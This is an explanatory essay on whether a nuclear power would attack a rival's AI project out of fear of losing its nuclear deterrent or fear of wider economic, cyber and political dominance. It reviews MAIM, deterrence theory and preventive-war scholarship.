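# Why a state might attack a rival's AI project: fear of nuclear disarmament or fear of wider dominance

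## Preventive attack on an AI project and the two fears behind it

A preventive attack on an AI project is an attack by one state on a rival's effort to build advanced artificial intelligence, meant to stop the rival from becoming more powerful. It could be a covert cyber intrusion that ruins months of work or a missile strike on a datacentre. Since late 2024, some strategists and AI researchers have debated whether nuclear powers would attack each other's AI projects, and they disagree about what would drive a government to try.

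Suppose two states, A and B, both have nuclear weapons, and A's intelligence service reports that B may have superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task) within a year. A has nothing close to it. A's leaders could have two different fears. The first, disarmament fear, is that B's AI might find a way to destroy, disable or intercept A's nuclear forces, so that A could no longer retaliate. The second, dominance fear, is that B might leave those forces alone but grow so much stronger in industry, conventional arms, cyber operations and political influence that A ends up subordinate anyway.

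In practice A's leaders would probably feel both fears at once, which makes it hard to tell which one would motivate an attack. One test is to imagine that they had a guarantee, and fully believed it, that their nuclear deterrent would survive whatever B's AI developed. If they would attack only without the guarantee, the motive is fear of disarmament. If they would attack even with it, fear of dominance is enough, even if they also fear disarmament. If they would not attack even without it, neither fear leads to an attack. No real government will ever get such a guarantee, so nobody can run the test, but it is useful for reading arguments. A reader can set aside every claim that depends on A losing its deterrent and check whether the rest still gives A a reason to risk war.

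The guarantee does not address the danger that B might lose control of its own AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats this as a threat to every state's survival and as a separate reason for sabotage. (Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang the founder of the data company Scale AI.) But a state that attacks for this reason is not worried about its rival's strength, so the test assumes that B stays in control.

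### Why attack before there is a threat to answer

Military writers distinguish preventive from preemptive attack. According to RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, a state attacks preemptively when it believes the enemy is about to attack and wants to strike first. A preventive attacker expects no imminent attack, but it expects the balance of power to shift against it and would rather fight sooner than later. The standard example of preemption is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which *Striking First* describes as possibly the only unambiguous preemptive war in a century. Prevention is more common. Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor is a classic case, and in 1914 German leaders preferred to fight then rather than some years later against an industrialised Russia, whose growth they overestimated.

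By this standard A's attack would be preventive, because B is building something and has no attack under way. The AI literature uses the terms loosely. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), for instance, uses "preemptive" for a strike on American datacentres and chip plants meant to stop a superintelligence project before it is finished. This is somewhat understandable, because a distant threat can come with a short deadline. Israel believed in 1981 that it had to act at once or lose the chance, and A might think the same about a project it can only stop before completion. The distinction still matters because international law accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defence but usually rejects a preventive one, which therefore does the attacker more political damage. A preventive attacker also needs less certainty. RAND's researchers point out that it may act on the mere possibility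 of a later attack if the expected harm from waiting looks too great.

B could promise to leave A alone, and both sides might sincerely want that promise, but A may not be able to rely on it. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, gives the standard explanation. Both states would prefer a deal to a costly war, but both know that the rising state's promise will be worthless once it dominates, so the declining state may choose to fight while it still can. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds the same mechanism behind preventive wars, preemptive attacks and fights over issues that affect future bargaining power. In each case, large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war.

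If superintelligence does what its believers expect, the shift in power would be about as large and rapid as one can imagine. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how this would affect an American promise not to "trample" other countries, meaning not to use AI to threaten their survival. Penalties that would deter the US from breaking the promise today might seem trivial once AI had made it vastly richer. Leaders also change, and those in office may want more once dominance is within reach. Patell and Guest do not think the problem is hopeless, because real adversaries will be unsure whether the US can gain such an advantage or would want to use it to threaten them. Making adversaries modestly more confident in American restraint may be enough to keep them from attacking.

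A secure deterrent helps with part of this. If A can still retaliate, B has a reason not to invade or destroy A, whatever B's leaders come to want. The deterrent does less to enforce B's promises about trade, hacking or A's allies, because a threat to start a nuclear war over tariffs is hard to believe.

### How far ahead is decisive?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, defines it in roughly this way. Superintelligence goes far beyond that level. Katzke and Futerman base their argument on superintelligence because the case for a sudden military lead is clearest there. A state might gain from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, and if that happens gradually, other states have time to keep up.

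Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, observes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that there is no finishing line, and that a country that reaches artificial superintelligence (ASI) a week early wins nothing automatically. The gap in capabilities matters more, along with whether it keeps growing. CNAS adds that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence, and could sometimes fail to do so.

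An AI capabilities gap matters most to a nuclear-armed rival when it affects second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear first strike. Pimpale (2026) writes in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that this capability has restrained the great powers since the late 1950s. Katzke and Futerman give the example of the US, which might win an all-out war with China but is not willing to lose a major city in the process. In 1990 the US and the Soviet Union agreed to give priority to "highly survivable systems", weapons that a first strike could not reliably destroy, so that neither would be tempted to strike first.

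To take the capability away, according to Pimpale in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, B would have to destroy almost all of A's missile silos, mobile launchers and nuclear-armed submarines, until too little remained to deter B. For Patell and Guest, B must instead reduce the expected damage from retaliation below a level that it would consider unacceptably disastrous. That level is a political judgement by B, and A can only guess what it is.

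Much of the literature says that A would attack to deny B a decisive strategic advantage, but people who agree on this may have different fears in mind. Patell and Guest define such an advantage as the ability to get one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely, and they stress that nobody knows whether AI could provide it. Katzke and Futerman write of a decisive *military* advantage, and they hold that superintelligence would give one only if it undermined the rival's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. Delaney allows that the US might hold a decisive advantage over China even if some Chinese warheads could still reach American cities.

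### Subnuclear dominance and strategic monopoly

Hendrycks and colleagues expect advanced AI to speed up all military innovation, and they sort the "superweapons" that might result by their effect on the nuclear balance.

Some weapons can give a state what the paper calls subnuclear dominance, the power to subdue rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence. Its examples are a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure, exotic electromagnetic pulse devices, and a new generation of drones. A strategic monopoly, by contrast, overturns the nuclear balance and leaves rivals subject to its holder's will. It would come from ways of tracking missile submarines in a "transparent ocean", AI that can pinpoint mobile launchers, or a missile defence good enough to stop a retaliatory strike.

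The guarantee in the test removes the tools of strategic monopoly and leaves A exposed to the rest, but in reality the two groups overlap. A cyberattack that wrecks a country's power and communications could also hurt the people and networks that command its nuclear forces. Hendrycks and colleagues also imagine AI that generates elaborate deceptions, leaving a government unable to tell what is going on around it, which would be dangerous in a nuclear crisis even if every missile still worked. A also could not tell in advance which kind of weapon B would get, since the same AI might produce either.

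The fear of dominance also covers more than subnuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss economic power separately and suggest that it may come to depend on how many AI chips a country has, because AI agents can stand in for a skilled workforce. CNAS lists five ways in which AGI could shift power between the US and China: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control and downstream political effects. Growth, information and politics could change which country gets its way without disabling either country's missiles.

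### Sabotage, from hacking to missiles

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that tries to gain sole control of advanced AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues coined the term by analogy with mutual assured destruction. They think the leading AI powers are already in this situation, because such projects are easy to spy on and damage, and that states should work to keep the situation stable.

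*Superintelligence Strategy* is ambiguous about whether MAIM rests on fear of nuclear disarmament or fear of wider dominance. It often describes strategic monopoly as what rivals will act to block, but it also says that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", which could arise without a threat to anyone's missiles. Delaney's restatement has the same ambiguity. It breaks MAIM into three claims: China will expect to be "near-totally disempowered" if the US alone has superintelligence, China will then attack, and the US will back down rather than risk a world war. Disempowerment here means either that the Communist Party loses power or that China stops being a great power, and a country can stop being a great power with its arsenal intact. Yet Delaney's reason for doubting the first claim is that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence.

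The attack could take many forms. Hendrycks and colleagues start with espionage to identify targets, followed by covert sabotage by hackers or insiders that leaves the rival's AI worse than its builders expected. Next are open cyberattacks on datacentres and power supplies, then physical strikes, which they consider "likely unnecessary", and finally wider hostilities or threats against targets unrelated to AI. Delaney's list includes deniable physical sabotage, the assassination of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes and even nuclear detonations. Delaney considers each step up in severity much less likely than the one below it, and counts the attacks as successful only if they delay the rival by at least six months.

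Katzke and Futerman think a nuclear power might find the risk of a limited attack on another nuclear power tolerable. Both sides would want to avoid nuclear war, so nuclear retaliation would not be certain. A state that believed it could wipe out its rival's lead with cyber or conventional weapons might prefer the risk of nuclear retaliation to permanent insecurity. The test of motive can therefore have different answers for different attacks, since a government with a guaranteed deterrent might well hack a rival's project but refuse to bomb it.

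### Possible attackers

Most of the literature treats China as the attacker and the US as the target because it assumes the US is ahead. A nuclear power that is behind in AI has the clearest motive to attack, but it need not be the one in second place. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason to attack than China, because China can hope to catch up in AI and Russia has no other way to compete. Such a third state could destabilize the race even if the two leaders had decided not to attack each other.

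The leader might also attack to protect its lead. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge preventive war unlikely overall, but more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. CNAS, an American think tank, already recommends an exercise to test when and how the US might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Here too, the test of motive is whether Washington would still attack if it knew that China's AI could never endanger the American nuclear arsenal.

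### Three positions

One view is that only the fear of nuclear disarmament is strong enough to make one nuclear power attack another. Katzke and Futerman call the loss of the nuclear deterrent "perhaps the clearest impetus for conflict", although they assume for the sake of argument that AI could cause this loss. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence is a key limit on what even technologically very powerful states can impose on weaker ones. If he is right, a state that trusts its deterrent has much less to fear from a rival's AI.

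The opposing view is that fear of dominance alone would be enough, because a state can lose most of what it cares about without losing its missiles. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), which models the US-China race as a game, gives this view some formal support. The simplest version is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring the most growth. Root introduces "wonder weapons" only in later versions, where they make matters worse. But these results depend on the payoffs Root chose, and sabotage in the model need not mean missile strikes.

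Others doubt that either fear would lead to an attack. Burdette and Demelash estimate that the risk is low, and *Demonstrating Restraint* places them at the opposite end of the range from Hendrycks and colleagues. An attacker would have to act on uncertain forecasts about an unfinished technology, against a country that can retaliate, and it might do better to catch up, harden its own forces or bargain. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a critique of MAIM, accepts that relations between the great powers could become more volatile, but recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience rather than threats of preventive war.

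## The case that only fear of nuclear disarmament would lead to an attack

The view that only fear of disarmament could make one nuclear power attack another's AI project comes from a short chain of reasoning:

1. No rival can conquer a state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons, except at a price that no rival would pay.
2. Such a state will therefore survive however far it falls behind in wealth or conventional arms.
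3. An attack on another nuclear power puts that survival at risk.
4. A state that values survival above everything else will take the risk only if its survival is already in danger, which means only if it is losing the ability to retaliate.

Most of this argument comes from Cold War scholarship on the "nuclear revolution", the idea that nuclear weapons changed how states keep themselves safe. Walt explains in *Rethinking the "Nuclear Revolution"* that a state with a secure second-strike force can protect its independence without defending its borders in the usual way, because it can threaten an aggressor with losses that outweigh the gains.

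### Why falling behind need not be fatal

Jervis, in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), argues that no country could win an all-out nuclear war, even by a low standard. He counts a country as a winner if it ends up better off than if it had made the concessions that would have avoided the war, though it may be worse off than before the war. Britain and France won the Second World War in this sense, since they gained nothing from it but would have suffered more under a Nazi victory. The standard fits preventive attack because a declining state usually goes to war to avoid something worse rather than to profit. If Jervis is right, giving in to B's demands would be better for A than an all-out war with B.

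Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, argues that if no state can be confident of disarming another in a first strike, "force comparisons are irrelevant". The British battleship Dreadnought made older battleships obsolete in 1906 because battleships have to fight each other. Missiles don't have to fight each other, so a state's missiles remain as dangerous as before, provided they survive, even if a rival builds better ones. Waltz allows one exception, a breakthrough in missile defence. States have often gone to war to make themselves more secure, but Waltz thinks a deterrent removes this reason for fighting because it works just as well for a country with less territory.

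Waltz thought even a small nuclear force could deter an attack, as his view of China in the late 1970s shows. An analyst writing under the name Justin Galen wrote that China had 120 to 160 missiles of doubtful reliability and 80 obsolete bombers, and that the Soviet Union had probably located nearly all of them. Galen wondered whether this force was enough to deter Moscow. Waltz replied that locating nearly all of them was not good enough, because a few missiles might still reach Vladivostok, Novosibirsk and Tomsk, and perhaps Moscow. He could see no objective worth that risk.

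B's lead over A might be much greater than the Soviet lead over China. The most lopsided contest of recent decades is between the United States and the states it has threatened. In *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, Waltz argues that none of those states could build an adequate conventional defence, and that only nuclear weapons can stop the US from imposing its will on other countries.

### The danger of attacking a nuclear power

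Waltz finds preventive strikes on states that have nuclear weapons, or may have them, "hard to imagine", mainly because the attacker could never be sure of destroying every warhead. He is writing about attacks on nuclear forces. A strike on datacentres would leave B's whole arsenal intact, so B could retaliate with all of it, but B would also have less reason to, since its survival might not be at stake. The main danger to A is escalation that neither government wants.

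Jervis takes seriously the danger that a limited use of force could grow into all-out war, which could happen in several ways. The destruction might take only hours or days, leaving little time to negotiate. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed over the Soviet Union, and Kennedy worried less about Khrushchev's intentions than about human error. But leaders may not always be this cautious. Jervis cites Alexander George and Richard Smoke's finding that, with very few exceptions, states that challenged deterrence believed beforehand that they could calculate and control the risks. A government might believe this much more easily about a covert hack than about a missile strike on American soil.

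### Do governments believe they are safe?

Jervis and Waltz describe what a sensible government would do, but real governments have often acted differently. In Gavin's *Book Review Roundtable*, a set of essays on Jervis's 1989 book *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution*, Nina Tannenwald points out that nuclear powers have kept building large conventional forces and trying to escape their vulnerability through missile defence and nuclear superiority. She thinks that leaders find vulnerability politically and psychologically unacceptable. If so, even a guarantee that its deterrent would survive might not reassure A much.

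Another contributor, Austin Long, asks why the Soviet Union felt deeply insecure in the 1980s when it had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. Part of his answer is that Jervis treated each side's ability to retaliate as fixed once it existed. Charles Glaser, also in the roundtable, says Long and Brendan Green have shown that the US was better at threatening Soviet nuclear forces than scholars had known. On this reading, Soviet leaders understood deterrence and feared losing it. Some of the evidence that governments ignore the theory may therefore be evidence that they fear disarmament.

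### Goldstein and Salib on losing the AGI race

The philosopher Goldstein and the law professor Salib (2025) apply the argument to AI in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, an essay for the website Lawfare. They accept that the only country with AGI could fly millions of expert combat drones and put vast numbers of artificial scientists to work on hypersonic missiles or bioweapons. That country might be able to win a conventional war against all other countries, and it might be tempted to start one before the others caught up.

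Even so, they think the main strategic question is whether AGI breaks nuclear deterrence, and that who gets AGI first matters less. If deterrence holds, the winner of the race will not "rule the world". If it fails, the world becomes far more dangerous whoever wins. They are unsure whether deterrence will hold.

Suppose the US loses the race but keeps a working arsenal. Goldstein and Salib expect it to lose much of its ability to project force abroad, partly because a rival with AGI could start and win proxy wars. The US could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, for example, but it could still deter an invasion of its own territory.

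That would be a huge loss for a country used to policing the globe, but Goldstein and Salib do not ask whether it would fight to avoid that loss, and they never discuss an attack on a rival's AI project. They expect a state that fears disarmament to harden its arsenal, let more people order a launch, or build a "dead hand" system that fires automatically. Their essay is good support for the claim that a working deterrent protects a state from conquest, but much weaker support for any claim about what would make a state attack.

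### How Katzke and Futerman get from superintelligence to war

Katzke and Futerman supply the missing step in the argument from a failing deterrent to an attack. They argue against people who want the US to race to superintelligence, and they adopt two of their opponents' premises without defending either.

The first premise is that superintelligence would give whoever built it a decisive military advantage, defined here as a sudden lead that also breaks its rivals' nuclear deterrents. The second premise is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence would mean, and put their survival and security first. Political scientists call this defensive realism. Such a state does not seek to expand, and the worst outcome for it is to be at an adversary's total mercy.

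If both premises are true, China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence. They would have to attack before the project was finished, because afterwards they could no longer deter the US. They would try to keep the attack limited.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the US might avoid this. Its rivals might not understand the stakes, but then they would not be racing and the US would have no reason to race either. The US might hide the project, which seems unlikely given the energy, chips and people involved. Or its rivals might think they had a good enough chance of winning, but in a race that close no one could slow down for safety without risking defeat. Rivals could also steal the research and keep pace without attacking. Better security would make theft harder, but it would probably concentrate the project in fewer places, where a single attack could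 do more damage.

Some of the paper's wording suggests that its argument might still work if superintelligence brought military superiority but left nuclear deterrence intact. The paper says that a decisive advantage can be characterised in several ways. To show that China and Russia have reason to worry, it quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wants democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991". But by the paper's own definition, an advantage that leaves deterrence intact is not decisive, because a state that can still destroy its rival's cities is not at that rival's total mercy.

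In an example that Katzke and Futerman use for a different decision, the US sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the US does not. If the US counts both outcomes as equally disastrous, it will build. The same reasoning could justify a dangerous attack if waiting looked even more dangerous. But if a state cared only about survival and had a guaranteed deterrent, waiting would carry almost no danger, and hardly any attack would be worth the risk.

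The argument needs nuclear disarmament mainly because Katzke and Futerman describe states as caring only about survival, and such states will fight only when their survival is threatened. The paper assumes that real governments are like this.

### Is disarmament fear necessary, or only the largest motive?

The strong version of the claim is that fear of disarmament is necessary for an attack, so a nuclear power that trusted its deterrent would not attack. The weak version is that this fear is the largest single motive, but other fears could add to it or sometimes be enough on their own.

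Waltz comes closest to the strong version, although he was writing in 1981 and did not discuss AI. Jervis accepts most of the same reasoning but not the strong version. He thinks it can be rational to start a war one expects to lose if the alternative looks even worse, and that people who find a situation intolerable are under psychological pressure to believe they can change it. He also warns that peace may not be assured even when both sides can retaliate. Katzke and Futerman's premises lead to the strong version, but they commit themselves only to the weak one when they call the loss of the nuclear deterrent "perhaps the clearest impetus" for conflict. Goldstein and Salib take no position on either version.

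The strong version is also hard to defend for every kind of attack. Waltz himself notes that Egypt attacked Israel in October 1973 for political reasons, without expecting a military victory. Most experts later assumed Israel to have nuclear weapons, and Egypt had no nuclear deterrent of its own to protect. Waltz could answer that much of the fighting was over occupied land, and that nuclear threats do not cover disputed territory. The strong version is therefore most plausible for attacks on something the victim clearly regards as vital. A missile strike on a national superintelligence project would probably qualify, but a computer virus might not.

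### Regimes that fall without a conquest

The most direct objection is that a government can lose power without its country being conquered. The leaders who would order an attack want to stay in office, and in some countries their lives may depend on it. B might use its AI to expose the secrets of A's leaders, fund their opposition or persuade millions of citizens that the government should go, and A's missiles would be of little use against any of this.

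Waltz concedes part of the point. He says that when a great power extends its nuclear protection to another country, deterrence is credible only if the threat comes from outside. If a regime is threatened mainly by factions at home, an outside power may still risk backing one of them. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 with its arsenal intact, so Chinese leaders could see the phrase "eternal 1991" as a threat even if they trusted every one of their missiles.

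The best reply is that an attack would not save the regime. The Cold War strategist Albert Wohlstetter imagined Soviet leaders launching a nuclear first strike in a desperate effort to save a failing government, perhaps because revolt was spreading towards Russia. Waltz asked how striking a country that could strike back would help them. War is also a poor way to stay in power. Jervis quotes the political scientist John Mueller, who observed that the Second World War annihilated the three regimes that brought it about. Waltz also expects other states to avoid provoking a nuclear power that is in serious trouble. When Hungarians rebelled in October 1956, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, assured Moscow that the US would not interfere.

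This reply is more convincing against Wohlstetter's scenario than against the scenario of an attack on an AI project. A nuclear strike on the US would not have stopped a revolt in Russia, whereas destroying B's datacentres might remove what A's leaders feared. They would still have to believe that B's AI could drive them from power, that an attack would delay it for long enough to matter, and that they could survive whatever followed. Soviet leaders did not attack the US in 1991, even though they were losing both their economic contest with the West and their hold on power. But destroying any single American project would not have saved them.

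## The case that fear of economic, cyber and political dominance would be enough

People who think fear of dominance would be enough can accept that nobody would dare to invade A while its nuclear arsenal works, but they think a great power would go to war to prevent other harms too. A government may care about its trade, its allies, its claims to nearby territory and its own hold on power, and nuclear weapons protect these less well than they protect cities. With a large enough lead in AI, B might build an economy many times the size of A's, gain the power to shut down A's infrastructure, win every regional dispute or get a hold over A's politics.

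### An economy many times larger

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, an analysis by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes how the leading country could gain a decisive strategic advantage just by growing until its economy dwarfs everyone else's. It could do this without acting aggressively or breaking any international norm. One argument that this is possible is that growth after AGI might be superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising.

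For example, suppose A and B start with equal economies, and A's doesn't grow until it gets AGI, a year after B. If AGI makes an economy double every year, B's economy is twice as large as A's by the time A gets AGI, and it stays twice as large because both then grow at the same rate. Now suppose instead that each doubling takes half as long as the one before: twelve months, then six, then three. After 21 months, B's economy has grown eightfold. A is nine months into its first doubling and has grown by about two thirds, so B's economy is nearly five times as large and the gap is still widening. No real economy could keep this up for long, but a few such doublings would turn a one-year lead in AGI into a huge economic lead.

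A lead can also compound in less dramatic ways. RAND has modelled two economies competing over AGI. In the model, better technology leads to wider use, the leader learns from that use how to improve the technology, and the profits pay for more hardware.

Whether growth would be anything like this fast depends on how much work AI can take over. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an essay on how fast an automated economy could expand, most economists expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth. The essay argues that these forecasts are too low by an order of magnitude if AI can automate all labour, but allows that full automation may never happen. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a RAND study, Sytsma (2025) estimates that forgoing autonomous AI until 2045 would have to bring other benefits, such as safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP to make up for the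 economic loss. Spread over two decades, even a loss that large would leave a country poorer than it might have been but would hardly put it at a rival's mercy.

A much larger economy would let B outbid A for allies, set the terms of trade for everyone else and outspend A on every kind of weapon. But B would have done nothing wrong by growing, so A would struggle to present an attack as self-defence. Forethought deliberately doesn't consider whether other countries would use force to stop the leader from pulling ahead, so its analysis shows why A might be afraid but not that it would attack.

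### Cyber power over critical infrastructure

B's AI might find flaws in A's software faster than A's engineers could fix them. B could then plant hidden access in A's power grid, water systems and banks, and leave it unused. After one short blackout, A's leaders would have to wonder in every later dispute what else B could switch off, and they could never be sure they had removed all of B's access. *The Path of Most Resistance*, an essay from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, treats information as the area where AGI could change international security most sharply. It cites cyberattacks on infrastructure as evidence that a technology can make countries more vulnerable even if it has no explosive force.

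A's nuclear weapons may still deter the most destructive cyberattacks. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) notes that American generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and that no rival has taken down the US power grid. If A made the same threat and B believed it, B could not safely use its most destructive cyberweapons. But nobody would believe a threat of nuclear war over an attack that stopped bank transfers for a day. B could therefore put steady pressure on A with attacks that were each too small to justify nuclear retaliation.

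### Losing regional disputes

Goldstein and Salib's example of the South China Sea also applies in reverse. If American AI made it hopeless for China to fight over Taiwan, Beijing would lose an option it has kept open for decades, even though all its missiles still worked. B would seldom have to fight in such disputes, because A would expect to lose and give way. A's neighbours would notice and align more closely with B, and no single concession would be worth fighting a nuclear war to avoid.

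This is perhaps the most plausible route for a state with unresolved territorial claims, since its leaders may regard the disputed land as part of their country. But it may not lead to an attack on an AI project. If A expects to lose its chance of taking the territory, it could try to take it now instead of bombing B's datacentres, which would be a less direct way of getting it.

B's conventional advantage might also be smaller than A fears. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that AGI might make better and faster decisions than people, but that opponents in war quickly learn to be unpredictable. If a footballer picks a side at random when taking a penalty, even a brilliant goalkeeper will guess right only half the time. Unpredictability limits the advantage of being clever in battle, though it doesn't help against an enemy with ten times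 as many drones. *The Path of Most Resistance* adds that AGI could cause strategic surprise only if armed forces had already integrated it. Militaries usually take years to absorb new technology, which would give A some warning.

### Influence and dependence

B might also gain power over A's politics by turning A's citizens against their government or by making A dependent on B's AI. Dependence would probably work more slowly. A's companies, hospitals and ministries might come to rely on B's AI because it was the best and cheapest available, and B could then raise the price, cut off the service or monitor how they used it. CNAS already wants the US to limit the reach of authoritarian digital infrastructure and offer other countries AGI compatible with democracy, so it evidently thinks a country can lose influence when others depend on its rival.

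But dependence is a weak reason for bombing. If A's economy already ran on B's AI, destroying B's datacentres would cripple A as well. A could instead ban B's systems before it came to depend on them, much as China blocks many foreign internet services. A government that controls its own information space can therefore address part of this threat without going to war, although a ban would cut its economy off from the best AI.

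### Why a declining power might fight

International relations theory gives some support to the idea that a state may attack because it is losing ground economically. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that major wars typically start when a dominant military power expects a deep and unavoidable decline. He distinguishes between military power, economic power and potential power, which is the population, resources and other assets that a state can later turn into the other two. A state that leads in military power but lags in the other two has the most to fear, because it will lose its lead and be unable to regain it. A declining state may attack a sole rival even if the two are roughly equal, but if there are several great powers, it must be much stronger than any of the others before it risks a war that could draw in the rest.

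Superintelligence would be an extreme form of potential power, because B could use it to improve almost everything else. A would then expect to decline a long way in a short time, which is when Copeland thinks war is most likely. Between nuclear powers, however, he expects leaders to take a harder line in crises and accept a greater risk of escalation, rather than choose all-out war. This suggests that A might hack B's project or sabotage it in some limited way, but it is less clear that A would fire missiles at it.

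In Copeland's theory, declining states mainly fear for their security, because a stronger neighbour may later attack or otherwise threaten them. If A fully believed that its deterrent would always protect it, it would lose much of its reason to fight. The theory therefore explains why an economic shift can frighten a state whose forces are still strong, but it gives much less reason to think that such a shift would frighten a state that is permanently safe from attack.

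Nuno Monteiro dealt with nuclear weapons more directly in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), which is about a world with one dominant military power. He argued that a lesser power with a survivable nuclear arsenal is safe from conquest, so it can leave the dominant power's military position unchallenged as long as its own economy can grow. If the dominant power tries to contain that growth, the lesser power may eventually be unable to afford forces that keep up with improvements in the dominant power's. This gives it a reason to build up its military and compete, even though its arsenal is safe today.

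Monteiro mainly predicts military build-ups and sharper competition, which may raise the risk of war, and he was not writing about attacks on a technology project. His condition also fits AI imperfectly, because B can take the lead in AI without slowing A's economic growth. The theory applies better if B also tries to hold A back, as the US does when it restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. A might then see B's lead and the restrictions as parts of one policy meant to keep A permanently weak.

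### Turning wealth into disarmament

Monteiro worries about growth because a state needs money to keep its deterrent working. This leads to the argument that B can later use its lead in wealth and research to build weapons that threaten A's missiles, even if that lead doesn't threaten them today.

Suppose A spends 1% of its GDP each year on nuclear forces, and B must spend five times as much as A on sensors, interceptors and hunter submarines to cancel them out. If the two economies are the same size, this costs B 5% of its GDP, which is more than most countries spend on their whole military. If B's economy is ten times larger, it costs B only 0.5%. B's researchers might also find cheaper ways of doing the job. Money alone may not be enough, because B would still have to destroy or intercept nearly every weapon, but a larger budget would let B try more approaches.

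The conversion argument depends on fear of disarmament. Fear of dominance can look sufficient because A would attack while its arsenal was still in perfect order and might cite only B's growth. But if A knew that its deterrent would survive whatever B's AI developed, conversion could never succeed, and A would lose this particular reason for attacking. The argument therefore supports the view that only fear of disarmament leads to an attack, as long as that view includes disarmament that may be some years away.

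The argument does affect when A would attack and what it would watch for. In Katzke and Futerman's scenario, the danger is a sudden lead that breaks the deterrent. If A worries about conversion, it might act much earlier, on reports about chips, research and growth. Outsiders would then see A attack a commercial datacentre while its own arsenal was still sound, and they might wrongly conclude that the attack had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

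Timing is also a problem for the argument. If B would need twenty years to turn its wider dominance into a threat to A's nuclear forces, A could spend those years building more submarines and mobile launchers, so it would have little reason to risk a war now. If B would need only one year, A would have a strong reason to act, but its fear would hardly differ from the fear that superintelligence would disarm it directly. The argument adds most between these cases, when B would need several years to threaten A's forces but A would lose the ability to stop B, or to keep up with it, much sooner.

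Without the conversion argument, the position has to depend on harm that B could do to A while A's deterrent still works. The most promising examples are the permanent loss of territory that A regards as its own and the fall of A's government, since leaders may care about preventing either as much as they care about national survival. Slower growth and a smaller share of world trade seem much less likely to justify the risk on their own.

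### How Hendrycks and Khoja argue that survival is at stake

Hendrycks and Khoja, who works at the Center for AI Safety, wrote their essay to defend MAIM against its critics. They argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers might quickly invent superweapons and gain "stunning battlefield advantages", and that it "might even undermine nuclear deterrence altogether". They think its ability to keep developing and fielding breakthroughs faster than anyone else would matter more than any particular weapon. Rivals can live with most military disadvantages, but falling behind in this way would probably let the leader dominate them completely. Because rivals could not trust a promise of peaceful use, they would see another state's exclusive superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence.

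Delaney and Peter Wildeford, another critic of MAIM, questioned whether any state could get that far ahead, given that the US and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a small lead could grow very quickly through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all the research needed to build better AI. They point out that most leading AI companies are planning for this. David Abecassis, another critic, worried that a recursion might take only days or weeks and leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years.

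Some critics also doubt that governments would have the foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja think governments need very little foresight, because intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. This is a good reason to expect espionage and plans for hacking, but a much weaker reason to expect a missile attack, which a national leader would have to order in full view of the world.

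Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a threat to sabotage another country's AI is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this description better fits the bid for dominance, which states could consider an act of war. They compare sabotage to American action against Iran's nuclear programme and call it preemption. Under the distinction in *Striking First*, sabotage would be preventive rather than preemptive unless the rival was about to attack.

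Hendrycks and Khoja's argument mostly uses the broad fear of dominance, with nuclear disarmament as its most extreme part. The activity they most want to deter, an intelligence recursion, supports this reading, because they would draw a line there whether or not anyone involved was working on missile defence or ways of finding submarines. But when they explain why sabotage would be proportionate, they describe a bid for complete power that could get around mutual assured destruction. They also say that a state could "obliterate its rivals" in a sentence about undermining nuclear deterrence. If a state had a guaranteed nuclear deterrent, its rival would still have its battlefield advantages and its lead in research, but Hendrycks and Khoja never argue that the state would risk a war over these alone.

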